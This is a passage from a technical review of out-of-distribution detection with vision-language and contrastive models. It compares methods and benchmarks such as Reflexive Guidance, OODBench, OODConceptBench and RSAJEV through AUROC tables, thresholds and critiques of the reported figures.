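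Choosing the names carefully also adds little in the one test that isolates its effect. With 200 bird species as the label set, the average AUROC was 98.57% with random words from WordNet and 98.69% with LLaVA's names. On near outliers, MM-OOD did somewhat better than EOE, with an average AUROC of 98.97% against 98.65%, but those tests used lists of only 10 and 20 classes.

*ANTS* is closer to Reflexive Guidance because its names come from test pictures, though CLIP again makes the decision. It starts with 10,000 negative labels and uses LLaVA-1.5 to replace them. With the 1,000 ImageNet names, it reports average AUROC of 97.75% and FPR@95 of 11.20%. Part of this advantage may come from learning about the outliers during the test, whereas Reflexive Guidance treats each picture separately.

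No known study has compared either method, or any later one, with Reflexive Guidance on the same images. Such a comparison could also use CLIP to score the 40 names that GPT-4o suggests for each image, though this would be of little use if GPT-4o declined to suggest names for many images.

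## Are images outside the label set also images the model cannot recognise?

Whether an image's class is on the user's list is a separate question from whether the model can recognise what the image shows. The answers can combine in four ways:

| | Model recognises it | Model does not recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Class on the list | a goldfinch called "goldfinch" | a junco called "a bird" |
| Class off the list | a caracal called "caracal" | a green bird mistaken for a lorikeet |

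On a label-set benchmark, the correct response is to accept both birds in the top row and reject both animals in the bottom row, whether or not the model recognises them. Rejecting an image can also take less knowledge than naming the animal in it. GPT-4o rejected the yellowhammer without naming it. It suggested "bunting", the bird's family, which was apparently enough to rule out the listed birds.

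### Common objects that are easy to miss

*OODBench* tests whether models notice ordinary objects, such as people and vehicles, in pictures where they are hard to spot. The pictures come from two collections of everyday photographs (COCO and LVIS) and two of street scenes (nuScenes and Cityscapes), which already record what each picture contains. CLIP and BLIP-2, both used as contrastive models, score each picture $x$ against each category $c$. A model flags an object as hard if

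$$S(x,c)<0.05\quad\text{or}\quad S(x,c)<\max_{c'\neq c}S(x,c')$$

Objects that both models flag make up the hard set, which has about 18,000 yes/no samples. Objects that only one model flags make up a simpler set of about 22,000 samples. People then inspect a sample of the results.

Many cases meet the second condition. In a picture of a dog, a sofa and a cup, only one of the three can have the highest score, so the rule flags the other two even if they are clearly visible. Much of the hard set therefore probably consists of secondary objects rather than unusual-looking ones.

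*OODBench* calls these cases out-of-distribution, but they are not outliers relative to a user's label list. If "cup" is on the list, the picture with the cup is inside the label set.

The models answer two questions about each object, "Does this image contain a [class]?" and "Does this image not contain a [class]?" The correct answers are opposite, so a model that always says yes scores 50%. The last column shows how often the models answered yes to the first question on the hard set.

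| Model | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, simpler set | Accuracy, hard set | Hard objects found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% | 71.0% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% | 65.9% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.7% | 68.7% | 66.3% | 70.2% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% | 57.1% |
| InternVL2-8B | 90.9% | 69.6% | 59.1% | 51.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.7% | 73.0% | 66.8% | 57.1% |
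| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4% | 64.7% | 68.7% | 49.6% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 89.1% | 64.4% | 61.1% | 43.5% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 84.8% | 63.0% | 60.7% | 30.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.8% | 64.5% | 63.2% | 41.5% |

The published table evidently swaps precision and recall for Qwen2.5-VL and DeepSeek-VL2, since the values fit the accuracies only when switched back. The last column corrects this.

Accuracy generally fell by 22 to 33 points between ordinary and hard objects. GPT-4o missed 4% of ordinary objects but 29% of hard ones. Qwen2.5-VL, however, did better on the hard set than on the simpler one.

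Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the accuracy of Gemini and InternVL2 on the hard set by about 10 points, but it didn't help them find more objects. InternVL2 found slightly fewer, 48.3% compared with 51.9% before. Its accuracy rose because it answered the negated question correctly about 90% of the time, up from 66%. The same instruction lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary objects from 92.0% to 78.1%.

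*OODBench* also includes a graded series of questions about pictures with at least two labelled categories. The model has to determine whether an object is present, then how many there are, and finally whether there are more of one kind than another. A comparison counts as correct only if the count is right too.

| Question | GPT-4o, ordinary | GPT-4o, hard set | Gemini, ordinary | Gemini, hard set |
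|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 94.8% | 76.4% | 91.4% | 72.3% |
| Count | 48.3% | 36.0% | 58.4% | 42.8% |
| Comparison | 30.8% | 24.4% | 35.6% | 27.9% |

On hard images, these two models lose the most points on presence questions, although the stated conclusion is that comparisons suffer most. The models already got most comparisons wrong on ordinary images, so their comparison scores had less room to fall.

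The hard set can't show whether generative models recognise more than contrastive ones, because its objects were selected using contrastive models' low scores. Some of the tested models, such as LLaVA-NeXT, use a CLIP image encoder, so they may share the weaknesses that put an object in the hard set. Selecting objects with two other contrastive models instead of CLIP and BLIP-2 changed GPT-4o's accuracy on the COCO pictures by only about 2 points, so the difficulty isn't specific to CLIP.

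### Concepts that contrastive models miss

*What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines less common subjects. Its benchmark, OODConceptBench, has 560 short phrases in seven categories, including recent, fictional and culture-specific things. The pictures come from web searches and image generators. Each picture is assigned one phrase, and the benchmark tests whether a model matches the picture to that phrase.

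Similarities from different models aren't comparable, so Luo and colleagues set a threshold for each model by the same rule. They took 2,000 background images of handwritten digits, pets and other common subjects, and recorded each image's highest similarity to any of the 553 phrases that still had pictures after filtering:

$$Z_i=\max_{p}\cos\bigl(I(X_i),T(p)\bigr)$$

The threshold is the 1,901st smallest of these 2,000 values. A new background image from the same mix would exceed it for any phrase at most 5% of the time. The thresholds ranged from about 0.10 to 0.58 across models, so a single cut-off would not have suited all of them.

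A model recognises a picture if the picture's similarity to its assigned phrase exceeds the threshold. The phrase doesn't have to score higher than the other 552, so this test is easier than choosing a class from a list.

The full set has 30,752 pictures, after CLIP ViT-B/32 filtered out those close to ImageNet classes. A harder subset keeps the 14,285 pictures that the same model scored as least similar to their phrases. All 37 tested models are contrastive. The table gives average recognition rates. Its last column covers only the four models from 2025, all versions of SigLIP2.

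| Category | Full set, all models | Harder subset, all models | Harder subset, 2025 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine detail and texture | 57.4% | 24.6% | 28.2% |
| Affected by change over time | 42.9% | 30.9% | 43.8% |
| Specific to a culture | 69.9% | 38.9% | 38.5% |
| Unusual environment | 67.5% | 42.6% | 50.8% |
| Unusual viewpoint or scale | 67.5% | 47.2% | 57.2% |
| Text that conflicts with the picture | 79.0% | 53.5% | 62.8% |
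| Synthetic or fictional | 84.1% | 68.9% | 86.0% |

The best model, EVA02-L/14 from 2023, recognised 79.8% of the full set and 59.6% of the harder subset. Later models weren't consistently better, but averages by year are a poor guide because the 2024 and 2025 groups each contain only one model family.

Some of the unrecognised pictures may be paired with the wrong phrase. People checked the files for technical faults but kept the phrases from the original searches. A picture that doesn't show what its phrase describes will usually have a low similarity to that phrase, which qualifies it for the harder subset. Web pictures make up 48% of the full set and 62% of the subset, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The full set therefore gives a safer estimate of what these models miss.

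In a side test, Luo and colleagues used a conventional confidence score to separate ordinary pet photographs from the benchmark's pictures. The AUROC was 83.0% for the full benchmark and 83.1% for its harder subset, although the average recognition rate across the 37 models was about 67% on the full benchmark and 42% on the subset. How recognisable the benchmark's pictures were therefore made almost no difference to detection. The choice of familiar images mattered much more. When low-resolution CIFAR-100 pictures replaced the pet photographs, the AUROC on the full benchmark fell to 39.5%.

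The benchmark images had the same average confidence whichever collection served as the familiar one, so the scores probably came from one fixed set of names rather than, say, the pet breeds. The experiment therefore doesn't quite test a label set chosen by the user.

### Satellite and aerial images

In remote sensing, a general model can have trouble recognising even the listed classes. Drawing on earlier literature, *RSAJEV* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes generative models in this field as always returning a fluent class name, with no reliable way to signal "unknown". Its own experiments cover one small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, fine-tuned on aerial scenes, so the results aren't zero-shot.

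The prompt lists the class names as lettered options, and the model answers with a letter in a single step. Its confidence is the highest probability it gives to any letter. The prompt has no option for rejecting the image, so detection depends entirely on this confidence.

Chen and colleagues compared this with a score based on reference pictures. For each listed class, they averaged the model's internal representation of 16 labelled pictures to get a prototype. A new picture counts as familiar if its own representation lies close to a prototype. They measured closeness by cosine similarity and by the Mahalanobis distance, which discounts directions in which the representations vary a lot anyway:

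$$d_j^2=(z-p_j)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-p_j)$$

$z$ represents the new picture, $p_j$ is the prototype of class $j$, and $\Sigma$ describes how the reference pictures vary. The tests left some classes from each of two collections, UCM and AID, out of the label set. The figures are AUROCs.

| Test | Fine-tuned on | Letter confidence | Cosine to prototype | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCM, 14 classes listed, 7 not | AID | 38.5% | 88.3% | 91.5% |
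| UCM, 14 classes listed, 7 not | the 14 listed classes | 76.4% | 91.2% | 94.3% |
| AID, 20 classes listed, 10 not | UCM | 73.2% | 99.4% | 98.7% |
| AID, 20 classes listed, 10 not | the 20 listed classes | 96.3% | 99.1% | 99.4% |

The paper emphasises the first row, where the model was more confident about unlisted classes than about listed ones. But that model classified only 27.4% of the pictures from listed classes correctly, so there is little reason to expect its confidence to be informative. The reversal disappeared when the model learned the 14 listed classes. In the last row, where it classified 97.5% of the listed pictures correctly, letter confidence was good at detecting pictures from unlisted classes.

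A model may need to recognise the listed classes for this kind of score to work, but that doesn't seem to be enough. The model in the third row classified 96.4% of pictures correctly when all 30 AID classes were on the list. When 10 classes were removed from the list, it accepted 92% of the pictures from unlisted classes at the threshold that accepts 95% of those from listed classes. That row needs checking, because the same model scored only 78.1% on UCM, the collection it was trained on.

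The prototypes did better in every test. They also had information that a list of names can't provide, because the reference pictures show what the listed classes look like from above. A user with open weights and 16 labelled pictures per class could copy the method, but a user of a commercial service could not.

### Which findings apply to hard images?

Findings that depend on the prompt should largely hold for hard images too. A model given 200 names must still produce 201 confidences, and InternVL2-26B would presumably still be biased towards names near the top of the list. Confidences should also remain crude, as Qwen2-VL-2B's results in low light suggest.

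Refusal rates measured on one benchmark probably won't hold on another. GPT-4o gave fewer valid responses on the low-resolution CIFAR-10 benchmark than on ImageNet-200, even though CIFAR-10's label list was shorter. Blurred or distant subjects may well cause more refusals than clear photographs.

The detection scores are the least transferable, because hard familiar images are supposed to pass. Suppose a detector gives only yes/no verdicts and accepts familiar images as often as GPT-4o found objects in *OODBench*, at 95.7% for ordinary ones and 71.0% for hard ones. If just 3% of familiar images were hard, the share accepted would be

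$$0.97\times 95.7\%+0.03\times 71.0\%\approx 94.9\%$$

That is below 95%, so the FPR@95 would rise to 100% even though the detector handled outliers as before. Answering a question about one object is easier than choosing among 200 names, so the real effect could be larger.

Reflexive Guidance may not help, because it depends on the model naming an outlier, which the model can't do for a subject it doesn't recognise. It could also cause errors on a familiar image that contains a small listed object. If "cup" is on the list and "sofa" isn't, a model given an image of a cup on a sofa would probably suggest "sofa" and then choose it over "cup". No known study has tested this.

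The rejection option also becomes harder to interpret, because in Kim and colleagues' prompt it covers both images whose name is missing from the list and images the model is unsure about. A clear photograph of a caracal needs another name added. A dark photograph of a junco would leave the model unsure, and the user might want a better picture rather than a longer list. Separate options, such as "something else" and "cannot tell", would let the model distinguish these cases, but whether it would use them correctly is untested.
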